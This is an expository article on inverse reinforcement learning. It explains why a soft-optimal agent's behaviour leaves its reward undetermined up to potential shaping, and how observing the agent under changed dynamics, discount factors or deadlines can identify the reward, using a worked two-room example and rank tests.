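# Identifying intrinsic rewards by observing behaviour across environments with varied dynamics or tasks

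## The problem, and what a single environment leaves undetermined

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, which is a number scoring each step, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the observed behaviour of a person, an animal or a computer program and infers the reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem an early formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They saw it as a way to teach machines skills from an expert's demonstrations and to find out which reward a natural system is optimising.

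Economists know much the same problem as dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and explains why anyone would infer a reward when copying the behaviour is easier. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past sales reveal little about what a cut would do. A model that only reproduced past purchases could not have predicted behaviour under untried tax rates, so Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used them to compute how the owners would buy and trade at those rates.

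Many different rewards fit the same behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the cost that the controller was minimising. According to the summary of current knowledge in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), an observer cannot in general recover the complete reward even from infinitely many observations. For at least one common model of choice, the remaining ambiguity can be determined exactly.

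### Rewards, policies and soft-optimal choice

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, dynamics T(s'|s,a), a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Here, "environment" means all of these except the reward. The dynamics give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s', and "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A reward is worth γ times as much if it arrives one step later. A policy π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and the agent aims to maximize the expected discounted sum of its rewards.

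Taken literally, this aim fits real behaviour badly. One action is normally the best in each state, so a strictly optimal agent would take that action every time, while people who face the same choice twice often choose differently. Machine-learning researchers deal with this by adding an entropy bonus. At every step the agent receives, on top of the reward, a weight λ times the entropy of its own choice, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). Entropy is zero when the agent always does the same thing and largest when it picks all actions equally often. The weight λ is the temperature. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the policy that maximises reward plus bonus "soft-optimal", and three equations describe it:

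Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s')

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

The first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. V(s), the value of state s, is what the agent can expect to collect from s onwards, including the bonus. Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and behaving soft-optimally afterwards. The third equation makes better actions more likely but gives every action some chance. The agent chooses more evenly among actions as λ rises, and comes closer to always taking the best one as λ falls towards zero.

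Economists instead attribute the apparent randomness to small shocks that the agent sees and the observer does not. The shocks change the appeal of each action from moment to moment, and the agent always picks the best one. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two accounts imply the same values and policy when the temperature is 1 and the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve) with mean zero and unit scale. No record of states and actions could then distinguish the two accounts, so the analysis below applies whether or not the agent really randomises.

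The discussion from here on uses a small example. An agent lives in two rooms, A and B, and has two actions, "stay" and "switch", which always work. The discount factor is 0.9 and the temperature is 1. The agent's reward is 1 for each step it spends in B and 0 for each step in A, whichever action it takes.

How often will it head for B? From either room one action leads to A and the other to B, so the agent's prospects from the next step on are the same wherever it stands now. The rooms differ in value only by the immediate reward, which gives V(B) − V(A) = 1. The action leading to B therefore beats the action leading to A by γ × 1 = 0.9 in Q. The third equation turns this gap into a probability:

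e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + 1) = 2.46 / 3.46 ≈ 0.71

The agent switches rooms 71 per cent of the time in room A and stays 71 per cent of the time in room B. Substituting V(B) = V(A) + 1 into the second equation gives V(A) = 0.9 V(A) + log(1 + e^0.9), so V(A) = 1.241/0.1 ≈ 12.41 and V(B) ≈ 13.41.

### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

Few agents do only one thing, and an observer often cares less about the goal of the moment than about what the agent brings to everything it does. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea its simplest mathematical form. They picture a person going through a working day: getting coffee, driving to the office, dealing with colleagues. Each task has its own goal, and into each the person carries the same concern for health and money and the same unwillingness to break moral or legal rules. In their model the two parts add up:

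total reward = intrinsic reward + task reward

or r = θ + R for short, where θ stays the same from task to task and R changes with the task. Behaviour responds only to the total. Their second example is a self-driving car. The task reward might pay for completing a parallel park, which is easy to specify, while θ holds the principles of good driving that people find hard to write down. A car that pursued R alone might park perfectly and box in its neighbours.

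In the additive model, "intrinsic" means whatever the agent carries across tasks. Psychologists instead use the word for motives that make an activity rewarding in itself, such as curiosity or the pleasure of helping someone. A driver's dislike of fines applies on every trip, so it belongs in θ, though a psychologist would call it extrinsic. A sudden fascination with one puzzle is intrinsic in the psychologist's sense, but it may vanish with the puzzle. The model's definition requires constancy across tasks, while the psychologist's leaves it as an empirical question. Whether a motive such as curiosity or kindness belongs in θ therefore has to be argued case by case.

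Amin and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state. A reward of the form r(s,a) is more general because it can represent motives that concern an act itself as well as its result. Rules of conduct seem to need this, because someone who refuses to lie may object to lying even when the lie changes nothing.

A single task does not determine how the total reward splits between θ and R. Suppose the task is to fetch coffee from a machine in room B, where the agent also has company. The total of 1 might be 0.7 for the coffee and 0.3 for company the agent likes, or 1 for the coffee and 0 for the company, or 5 for the coffee and −4 for company the agent detests. An observer who knows both the task reward and the total can find the intrinsic reward by subtraction, but one environment does not reveal the total either.

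### One free number per state

Cao and colleagues work out exactly which total rewards are compatible with a soft-optimal agent's behaviour. Their observer has ideal information: the dynamics, the discount factor, the temperature and the policy itself, with no sampling error. The theorem is as follows. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then exactly one reward makes π soft-optimal and has v as its value function, namely

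r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s')

One direction of the proof follows from rearranging the third equation above. Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Substituting the definition of Q and solving for r gives the formula, with v equal to the true value function V. So the true reward always has this form, and the observer knows every term on the right-hand side except v.

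The converse shows that the observer cannot determine v. If we choose any v and define r by the formula, then r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s') equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Substituting this into the second equation gives λ log Σ π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to one. Hence v satisfies the equation that defines the value function. Cao and colleagues show that this solution is unique, because the largest difference between two solutions is at most γ times itself and must therefore be zero when γ is below 1. The arbitrary v is thus the value function for the reward built from it, and the third equation then returns the observed policy π.

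Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, the reward has n × k numbers. The policy supplies k − 1 independent numbers for each state, because the k probabilities must sum to one. That leaves n × k − n × (k − 1) = n numbers undetermined, one for each state.

The reason is that an agent choosing in state s compares its actions with each other, so anything that raises the value of all of them equally doesn't affect the choice. The method in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) has the same limit for learned policies with continuous actions. It ranks the actions within any one state exactly, but an unknown offset for each state makes comparisons between states ambiguous. An observer sees which action the agent prefers in each state but learns nothing directly about the value of being in that state. These state values determine how much of an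 action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from where it leads.

Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving this result in economics in 2002, for dynamic discrete choice, nearly two decades before Cao and colleagues derived it for agents with an entropy bonus. The result also does not depend on the precise form of the randomness. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analyse a second common model, the Boltzmann-rational agent, which computes values as if it would always act optimally but then chooses actions at random, with better actions more likely. They find that its policy leaves open exactly the same rewards as the soft-optimal policy.

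### A rival reward in the two rooms

In the two-room example, the reward has four entries and the policy fixes two independent numbers, so v(A) and v(B) remain free. The observer sees that the agent takes the action leading to B with probability 0.711 (logarithm −0.341) and the action leading to A with probability 0.289 (logarithm −1.241).

Putting the true values, v(A) = 12.41 and v(B) = 13.41, into the formula recovers the true reward. For switching from A, it gives −0.341 + 12.41 − 0.9 × 13.41 = 0. For staying in B, it gives −0.341 + 13.41 − 0.9 × 13.41 = 1. The formula also gives the correct rewards for the other two entries.

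Now suppose the observer guesses that both rooms have the value 12.41. The last two terms of the formula then equal 0.1 × 12.41 = 1.241 for every room and action. The action leading to B earns −0.341 + 1.241 = 0.9, and the action leading to A earns −1.241 + 1.241 = 0. Under this rival reward, the agent gets 0.9 for performing the action that normally takes it to B ("switch" in A and "stay" in B) and nothing for being in B.

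The rival's predictions are easy to check without the theorem. Each room now has one action with reward 0.9 and one with reward 0, so the rooms are equally valuable and future rewards cancel when the two actions are compared. The gap in Q is still 0.9, and the agent still heads for B with probability 0.71.

Many more rewards give the same behaviour. With v(A) fixed at 12.41, there is one for each value of d = v(B) − v(A), and its four entries are 0 for staying in A, 0.9 − 0.9d for switching from A, 0.9 + 0.1d for staying in B, and d for switching from B.

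| Reward | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being in B is worth 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival: 0.9 for the action that normally leads to B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Staying earns nothing in either room | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 | −9 |

The last row describes an agent that gains 9 by moving from A to B and loses 9 by moving back. This reward seems very different from a mild preference for room B, but it also produces 71 per cent in each room.

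### Potential shaping

If two rewards explain the same policy, subtracting one instance of the formula from the other cancels the policy term. The rewards therefore differ by the difference between their value functions in the current state, minus γ times the expected difference in the next state. Up to a sign, this is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They wanted to give learning algorithms extra hints without changing the best behaviour. Their solution was to add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s', where the potential Φ can be any function of the state.

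The additions cancel along any path. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second contributes γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)), and so on. Each potential after Φ(s₀) is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(s₀) remains in the long run. This changes the value of every course of action from s₀ by the same amount, so the agent has no reason to choose differently. Conversely, for soft-optimal agents, every reward that induces the same policy as the true reward is a shaped version of it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) states both results. The equivalence class, the set of rewards that the observations cannot distinguish, therefore consists of the true reward and all its shaped versions.

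How much this matters outside the observed environment depends on whether the shaping term uses the state where the agent actually lands. In Ng and colleagues' version it does, so shaping leaves behaviour unchanged under any dynamics. For example, a reward of 1 for being in B can be shaped with Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(A) = 0. The −Φ(s) term cancels the reward for being in B, and the γΦ(s') term gives 0.9 on arrival there. The reward now comes one step earlier, but it leads to the same behaviour however the doors work, provided that the discount factor remains 0.9.

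The rival in the table looks almost identical, but it rewards choosing the B-bound action rather than arriving in B. While the doors work normally, the two always happen together. If somebody rewired the doors to swap the effects of "switch" and "stay", an agent that wanted to be in B would learn to choose the other action, whereas an agent with the rival reward would keep choosing the old one. A reward of the form r(s,a) depends on the original dynamics because it averages over next states. This is why a second environment can separate the true reward from the rival even though both belong to the same equivalence class in the first.

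### A constant, a scale and the places nobody saw

Part of the freedom in v does not matter in tasks that go on indefinitely. Raising v by the same amount c in every state adds (1 − γ)c to every entry of the reward; in the two rooms, raising both values by 10 adds 1 everywhere. An agent that receives an extra 1 at every step regardless of what it does has no reason to change its behaviour. If the agent could end the task, however, a bonus for every further step would be a reason to carry on. For continuing tasks, behaviour can therefore identify the reward at most "up to a constant", and of the two free numbers in the example, only d is a problem.

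Not knowing the temperature λ adds a further ambiguity, because the soft-optimal policy depends on Q only through Q/λ. If being in B were worth 2 and the temperature were also 2, the gap in Q would be 1.8. Dividing by λ would bring it back to 0.9, and the agent would again head for B 71 per cent of the time. The observer therefore cannot tell a weak preference in a consistent agent from a strong preference in an erratic one. Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by taking λ as known, which is a considerable assumption for real people.

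States that the agent never visits add to the ambiguity. The theorem assumes that the complete policy is known, but an observer has to estimate π(a|s) from a record by counting how often the agent took action a in state s. A soft-optimal agent eventually tries every action, so the counts eventually cover every state it can reach. Skalse and colleagues prove that a record of such an agent leaves undetermined whatever the policy leaves undetermined, plus the reward of every transition that the agent could not reach from where it started. If the building had a third room with no door, the agent would move between A and B in the same way whether it loved or dreaded that room.

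Skalse and colleagues also consider rewards that depend on where the agent lands, r(s,a,s'), which add another ambiguity because only the average reward over possible next states affects behaviour. Suppose the door to B worked four times in five. A reward of 1 for reaching B and 0 for failing would average 0.8, as would a reward of 0.5 for reaching B and 2 for failing. Watching the agent under those odds would not reveal which reward it had. Rewards of the form r(s,a) avoid this ambiguity because they are already averaged over next states.

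### An agent that makes no mistakes

A strictly optimal agent reveals less about its reward than an agent with an entropy bonus. Its choices show only that, in each state, the Q of the chosen action is at least as large as the Q of any other, not how much larger it is. Skalse and colleagues give the exact set of rewards that remain. A reward fits if there is a function Ψ of the state such that r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) Ψ(s') equals Ψ(s) for the optimal actions and falls short of it, by any amount, for all others. Cao and colleagues point to the degenerate case of a constant reward, which makes every action optimal and is therefore consistent with any behaviour.

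In the two rooms, a strictly optimal agent that wants to be in B goes there and stays, whether B is worth a hundredth or a hundred. The soft-optimal agent's lapses show how strongly it prefers B. Because it heads for A 29 per cent of the time, the observer can calculate that the action leading to B is better by 0.9. This estimate is only as accurate as the model of the lapses. If the agent errs for other reasons, such as habit, the 0.9 does not measure how much better the action is.

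### Assumptions that pick out one reward

Researchers who have only one environment usually add an assumption until a single reward is left. For a soft-optimal agent the most natural one is that the reward depends on the state alone. Cao and colleagues show when this is enough. Call two states linked if some state offers a possible move to each of them, and let links form chains. When the dynamics are deterministic, the observer can identify a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. (With random dynamics the same holds if the agent has enough sufficiently different actions.)

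The two rooms meet this condition, since from A the agent can go to either. The entries above confirm this, because staying in A and switching from A earn the same only if 0.9 − 0.9d = 0, which makes d equal to 1 and gives the true reward. The rival remains possible only because the reward may depend on the action. Redefining "state" to include the last action taken would not solve this, because the four resulting states would fall into two pairs with no link between them, and the condition would fail.

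The assumption is harmless when the motive is a preference about where to be. But Amin and colleagues want to place rules of conduct in θ, and for these the assumption rules out the possibility that the agent cares about the act itself.

Economists more often fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost the modeller takes as given. Kang shows that an anchor identifies everything else, and describes it as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. This is right for behaviour in the observed environment, because each equivalence class contains exactly one reward that satisfies the anchor. But which reward the modeller recovers depends on the anchor. Setting the A-bound action to zero in both rooms yields the rival, while setting "stay" to zero yields the agent that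 gets 9 for entering B and loses 9 for leaving. Unless the modeller independently knows the anchor's true reward, as one might know the price of an engine, the choice among these rewards is a convention.

Some methods make such a choice implicitly. Cao and colleagues observe that a popular family of maximum-entropy algorithms in effect treats the value function as constant, as though the agent never looked beyond the present step. In the two rooms, a constant value function means d = 0, so someone using such a method would conclude that the agent enjoys pressing the button and does not care where it ends up. The agent's behaviour in this environment could not disprove that conclusion.

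## How a change in dynamics or discount narrows the set of rewards

A soft-optimal agent's policy in one environment determines its reward only up to one free number per state. The observer might also see behaviour in a second environment with the same states and actions but different dynamics, a different discount factor, or both. The behaviour can come from the same agent or a different one, as long as the total reward r(s,a) is the same in both environments. The second policy alone would also leave one free number per state, but the true reward has to fit both policies, and most of the rewards that fit the first will usually not fit the second.

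### From two policies to linear equations

Let T₁, γ₁ and π₁ be the dynamics, discount factor and policy in the first environment, and T₂, γ₂ and π₂ those in the second. The formula from the previous section, which lists every reward compatible with a policy, holds in each environment with that environment's own value function:

r(s,a) = λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s'|s,a) v₁(s')

r(s,a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s'|s,a) v₂(s')

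Both right-hand sides equal the same reward, so they equal each other. Setting them equal removes r, and moving the policies to one side gives

[v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s'|s,a) v₁(s')] − [v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s'|s,a) v₂(s')] = λ log π₂(a|s) − λ log π₁(a|s)

The observer knows everything here except the two value functions. With |S| states and |A| actions, each state-action pair gives one linear equation, so there are |S| × |A| equations in 2|S| unknowns. Once the observer has v₁, the reward follows from the first formula.

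If the equations have no solution, no single r(s,a) explains both policies, so either the reward changed between the environments or the model of the agent's behaviour is wrong. If they have a solution, they have infinitely many, because adding a constant c to the reward everywhere raises v₁ by c/(1 − γ₁) and v₂ by c/(1 − γ₂) without changing either policy. This ambiguity is harmless in continuing tasks, but the observer still needs to know whether the solutions differ in any other way.

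### The value-distinguishing condition and the rank test

Take two solutions and subtract one from the other. The policies cancel, and the differences w₁ and w₂ between the value functions satisfy

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s'|s,a) w₁(s') = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s'|s,a) w₂(s') for every s and a

The left-hand side is a change in the reward that does not affect behaviour in the first environment, and the right-hand side is one that does not affect behaviour in the second. A change that has both forms therefore affects behaviour in neither environment, so the observer cannot detect it. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments "value-distinguishing" if this equation forces at least one of w₁ and w₂ to be constant. They prove that for such a pair, either no reward fits both policies or the observer can identify the reward up to a constant.

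It is hard to check the condition in this form, because it concerns every possible pair of functions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a routine calculation. They collect the coefficients of the equations in a matrix with one row for each state and action and one column for each of the 2|S| unknowns. For each action a, the rows consist of the block I − γ₁T₁ᵃ next to the block −(I − γ₂T₂ᵃ), where I is the identity matrix and Tᵃ is the table of transition probabilities under that action. The rank of this matrix is the number of its rows that are linearly independent, in other words the number of equations that add something new. The observer can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if

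rank = 2|S| − 1

The number of columns minus the rank is the number of independent ways the value functions can vary without violating the equations. Adding a constant to the reward is always one of these ways, so the rank is at most 2|S| − 1. If the rank equals 2|S| − 1, the reward is determined up to a constant. If the rank is lower, some other pair w₁, w₂ also solves the equations and changes the reward by more than a constant.

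Rolland and colleagues also show that their test is equivalent to the value-distinguishing condition. If w₁ is constant, the left-hand side of the equation above is the same number everywhere, since transition probabilities sum to one, and only a constant w₂ makes the right-hand side equal that number everywhere. A value-distinguishing pair therefore leaves the reward exactly one degree of freedom. Anyone who knows the two environments can run the test before observing any behaviour, because the policies appear only on the right-hand side of the equations.

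### Locking the door

In the two-room example, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends in B, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1. In the second environment, the door between the rooms is locked, so both actions, including "switch", leave the agent where it is.

The true agent has no reason to prefer either action behind a locked door. It earns 0 in A and 1 in B whatever it does, so it chooses 50/50 in both rooms, and the logarithm of each probability is −0.693. With the original doors the logarithms were −0.341 for the action leading to B and −1.241 for the action leading to A. The four equations are:

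| Room and action | v₁(A) | v₁(B) | v₂(A) | v₂(B) | Right-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.548 |
| A, switch | 1 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.352 |
| B, stay | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.352 |
| B, switch | −0.9 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.548 |

The first row, for example, contains v₁(A) − 0.9 v₁(A) = 0.1 v₁(A), because staying in A leads to A. Its right-hand side is −0.693 + 1.241 = 0.548.

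Subtracting the first row from the second leaves (0.9, −0.9, 0, 0). Subtracting the third from the fourth leaves (−0.9, 0.9, 0, 0), which is the negative of the first difference. Only three of the four rows are therefore independent, so the rank is 3. This equals 2 × 2 − 1, so this pair of environments passes the test.

The same subtraction gives 0.9 v₁(A) − 0.9 v₁(B) = −0.9, so v₁(B) − v₁(A) = 1. This difference is the d that one environment left undetermined, and d = 1 gives the true reward. The first row then gives v₁(A) − v₂(A) = 5.48. A direct calculation confirms this, since v₁(A) was 12.41 and an agent locked in A collects only its entropy bonus, so v₂(A) = log 2 / 0.1 = 6.93. The only remaining unknown is the constant v₁(A).

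With the door locked, both actions lead to the same future, so the agent's choice depends only on their immediate rewards. The rival reward from the previous section gives 0.9 for choosing "switch" in A whether or not the agent moves, so an agent with that reward still chooses it about 71 per cent of the time. The stranger agent in the earlier table, which gains 9 for switching from A and loses 9 for switching from B, would choose "switch" in A more than 99.9 per cent of the time. All three agents behaved identically while the door worked.

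Because one of the four equations is redundant, behaviour can also contradict the model. Any r(s,a) that fits the original policy must make "switch" in A exactly as likely as "stay" in B once the door is locked. If the agent instead chose "switch" 71 per cent of the time in both locked rooms, no fixed r(s,a) could explain this.

All this assumes the agent knows about the lock. An agent that had not noticed it would behave as before, choosing "switch" in A and "stay" in B 71 per cent of the time, and the observer would wrongly conclude that the agent had the rival reward.

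### How much has to change

If the discount factor is the same in both environments and one action is unchanged in every state, as "stay" is here, then the equation for that action has the same dynamics on both sides. This forces w₁ and w₂ to be the same function w. For every action that did change, the average of w over next states must be the same under the old and new dynamics. A change in dynamics therefore gives information only about the states between which it moves probability. The lock sends an agent that would have reached B back to A, so w(A) must equal w(B).

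In a larger building, one lock may not be enough. Suppose there is a third room, C, and the agent can go directly from any room to any other. A lock that blocks only the move from A to C forces w(A) = w(C) but leaves w(B) free. The rank is 4, and identification requires 5. If the observer also sees the agent when the only lock is on the way from A to B, then w(A) = w(B) as well, and only the constant remains undetermined.

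Rolland and colleagues extend the test to three or more environments. With three, the matrix has a column for each state in each environment. One set of rows compares the second environment with the first, and another compares the third with the first. Identification up to a constant requires rank 3|S| − 1, which is 8 for the three rooms. Each further environment adds another set of rows and |S| more columns, so the required rank for n environments is n|S| − 1.

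Passing the test may still be of little practical use if the environments are almost the same. Cao and colleagues point out that the equations should also be well conditioned, so that small errors in the observed policies don't produce large errors in the reward. Suppose the door, instead of being locked, jams once in a hundred attempts. The rank is still 3, but the true agent would now choose "switch" in A 71.08 per cent of the time, and the rival 71.10 per cent. The observer would need several million recorded choices to reduce sampling error to the size of that difference. Errors in estimating the dynamics can also change the rank itself.

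### Changing only the discount

The dynamics do not have to change at all. If they are the same in both environments and only the discount factors differ, the equation for w₁ and w₂ rearranges to

w₁ − w₂ = Tᵃ(γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂) for every action a

The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so subtracting one action's equation from another's gives (Tᵃ − Tᵇ)(γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂) = 0. If the differences between actions are varied enough, γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ must be constant, which in turn makes w₁ and w₂ constant. Rolland and colleagues derive the exact condition, which is that the matrix stacking the differences Tᵃ − Tᵇ between one fixed action a and every other action b has rank |S| − 1. They note that the same condition is required to identify a state-only reward from a single environment. With deterministic dynamics, it therefore holds exactly when chains of links connect all the states.

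The two rooms meet the condition because the difference between "stay" and "switch" has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and therefore rank 1. Suppose the discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.5 and the doors keep working. For every reward that fitted the original policy, the advantage in Q of the action leading to B becomes 0.9 − 0.4d. The true reward has d = 1, so the advantage falls to 0.5 and the agent heads for B 62 per cent of the time. With the rival reward, d = 0 and the agent still heads there 71 per cent of the time. With the rewards of 9 and −9, the figure rises to 99 per cent. A less patient agent gives more weight to the immediate reward for an action relative to where the action leads.

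An example by Rolland and colleagues, with three states and two actions, fails the condition. The chance of moving to the third state is the same under both actions (0.3 from the first state, 0.2 from the second and 0.5 from the third), so the difference between the two actions' transition matrices has rank 1, but identification needs rank 2. With any two discount factors, the full matrix has rank 4 instead of the required 5. Adding a third discount factor is enough, because the matrix for three environments has the required rank of 8.

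Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors are always enough when an agent controls a single number subject to random noise and its reward is a quadratic function of that number and its action. In every case, however, the observer must know both discount factors, which is a demanding requirement when the agents are real people.

A known deadline can replace the second environment. On the last step, the agent has no future to consider, so it chooses as it would if the door were locked. In the two-room example, if there is nothing to gain after the end, the true agent heads for B 71 per cent of the time with two steps left and 50 per cent of the time on the last step. The rival heads for B 71 per cent of the time on both steps. Cao and colleagues show that such a record identifies a time-independent reward r(s,a) up to a constant if the agent can reach every state from its starting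 point in the same number of steps, and if its possible sequences of actions differ enough in how long they keep it in each state. The observer must know what the agent receives at the end, and needs records of many runs because the policy depends on the time left.

### Tests in simulation

Both groups checked their theorems on artificial agents. Cao and colleagues generated a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions and computed the soft-optimal policy for a known reward. They searched numerically for a reward that would reproduce the policy, starting from six random guesses. Using only the policy for a discount factor of 0.95, the search reproduced that policy almost perfectly each time but did not find the true reward. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, every search came close to the true reward up to a constant. The remaining errors were about ten times smaller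 than before, and the team attributes them to the search procedure.

Cao's team did not check whether these environments met the value-distinguishing condition. Rolland and colleagues did check theirs, using random dynamics with 18 states and 5 actions. Identification requires the matrix to have rank 2 × 18 − 1 = 35, and it did for all 100 random seeds. This is encouraging but not surprising, since the matrix has 90 rows of random numbers and only 36 columns, so its rank would fall short only by coincidence.

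Their second, more structured test has an agent move up, down, left or right on a grid of 100 squares. At each step there is a fixed probability that the agent moves to a random neighbouring square instead of the intended one. The reward depends on both the square and the action, with penalties of 30 for moving right, 20 for moving down and 10 for moving left, so a method that assumed a state-only reward could not represent it. The team compared noise levels of 0.4 and 0.2 with the discount factor fixed at 0.9, and the environments passed the rank test. Varying the discount factor with the noise fixed also worked. In both cases the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant.

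These experiments confirm the algebra, but they provide little evidence about human behaviour, because the simulated agents were built to be soft-optimal and the observer knew their exact policies. The theory is somewhat more general than the simulations. Rolland and colleagues show that their results still hold if any strongly convex function replaces the entropy bonus, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend results on identifying rewards to infinite sets of states and actions.

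### Rewards for where the agent lands

So far the reward r(s,a) has been the same function in both environments. In any one environment, a reward r(s,a,s') that also depends on the next state reduces to this form by averaging over next states. But the average depends on the dynamics, so a fixed r(s,a,s') can produce a different r(s,a) in each environment. In that case the theorems above no longer apply.

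For this more general form, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a soft-optimal policy determines r(s,a,s') up to a combination of potential shaping and "S'-redistribution", which moves reward between possible next states without changing the average. The possible shaping terms, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), depend on the discount factor but not on the dynamics, while the possible redistributions depend on the dynamics but not on the discount factor. New dynamics can therefore rule out some redistributions, but they cannot rule out any shaping terms if the discount factor stays fixed.

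In the two-room example, the shaped reward from the previous section gives 0.9 for landing in B, including when the agent was already there, instead of 1 for being in B. With the door locked, neither action lands the agent in B if it starts in A, and both do if it starts in B, so an agent with this reward also chooses 50/50. An observer who assumed a reward of the form r(s,a) would solve the locked-door equations and conclude that the agent values being in B, even if it actually values landing there.

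Lowering the discount factor to 0.5 separates the two. "Landing in B" pays as soon as the agent acts, so the action leading to B keeps its advantage of 0.9 and the agent still chooses it with probability 0.71. "Being in B" pays one step later, which reduces the advantage to 0.5 and the probability to

e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) = 1.65 / 2.65 ≈ 0.62

The following table gives the probability that an agent in room A chooses "switch" under four rewards.

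| Reward | Original environment | Door locked | Discount factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in B is worth 1 | 71% | 50% | 62% |
| Landing in B is worth 0.9 | 71% | 50% | 71% |
| Rival: 0.9 for the action that normally leads to B | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| 9 for switching from A, −9 for switching from B | 71% | over 99.9% | 99% |

Neither change alone separates all four rewards. The lock does not distinguish the reward for being in B from the reward for landing there. The lower discount factor does not distinguish the reward for landing in B from the rival, since the two coincide while the doors work.

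Confusing a reward with its shaped versions does not make predictions worse if the discount factor stays the same. The confusion matters if an observer expects the discount factor to change or wants to know what the agent values.

### Things the agent cannot influence

Some rewards remain hidden even when the reward has the form r(s,a) and both the dynamics and the discount factor vary. Suppose that it rains at random on half of all steps, and that the agent likes rain and gets an extra reward of 1 on each rainy step. With a discount factor of 0.9, future rain is always worth 0.9 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 4.5 to the agent, so the bonus adds 5.5 to the value of a rainy step and 4.5 to that of a dry one. On any given step it adds the same amount to "stay" as to "switch", so the agent's choices do not change. In a drier town, where it rains on one step in five, the bonus adds 2.8 on rainy steps and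 1.8 on dry ones, again equally for both actions. Observing the agent in more climates therefore cannot reveal whether it likes rain.

Rain is an exogenous variable here because it depends only on its own previous value, not on the agent's actions or the rest of the state. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state contains such a variable, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant. This holds even if the variable affects everything else, for instance because rain floods the corridor and makes "switch" less reliable, and even if it behaves differently in each environment.

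Their proof constructs the undetectable change. For a variable with two values, they look for functions w₁ and w₂ that depend only on that variable and satisfy the equation for undetectable changes. This leaves two linear equations in two unknowns, which always have a solution when the discount factor is below 1. The matrix's null space therefore has at least one dimension besides the overall constant, so its rank is below 2|S| − 1. If the variable has more values, the observer can add a separate constant to the reward for each value.

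Exogenous variables are common in economics, where a firm has to take the weather, customer demand or the stock market as given. Rolland and colleagues tested a standard investment model in which a firm chooses how much capital to build up while its productivity fluctuates regardless of what it chooses. With 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity, the model has 400 states, so identification requires rank 799. Two environments that differed only in the size of the productivity shocks gave rank 552, which leaves 248 free numbers. Productivity accounts for 20 of these, one for each level. Most of the others presumably remain because investment adds to capital in the same way in both environments, so comparing them reveals little about how the firm values capital.

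While the agent cannot influence the weather, its preference for rain does not affect its behaviour. If it could choose which town to live in, that preference would matter, and earlier observations would not help to predict its choice. Exogenous variables therefore prevent complete identification, but useful prediction is still possible in environments where they stay exogenous. An observer who knows that the reward combines a few given features may also be able to recover the reward in full.

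### The total and its parts

These methods recover only the total reward. We can infer from the locked door that a step in B is worth 1 more to the agent than a step in A, but not how much of that difference comes from the coffee and how much from the company. The two parts enter every equation only as a sum, so no further change of doors or discount factors can separate them. The methods also require the task to stay the same. If the coffee machine broke down on the day somebody locked the door, the two policies would no longer share a reward and the equations would not hold.

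The table shows how much of the total reward remains undetermined in each case. "The discount test" is the requirement that the differences between actions have rank |S| − 1.

| What the observer sees | Form of the total reward | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
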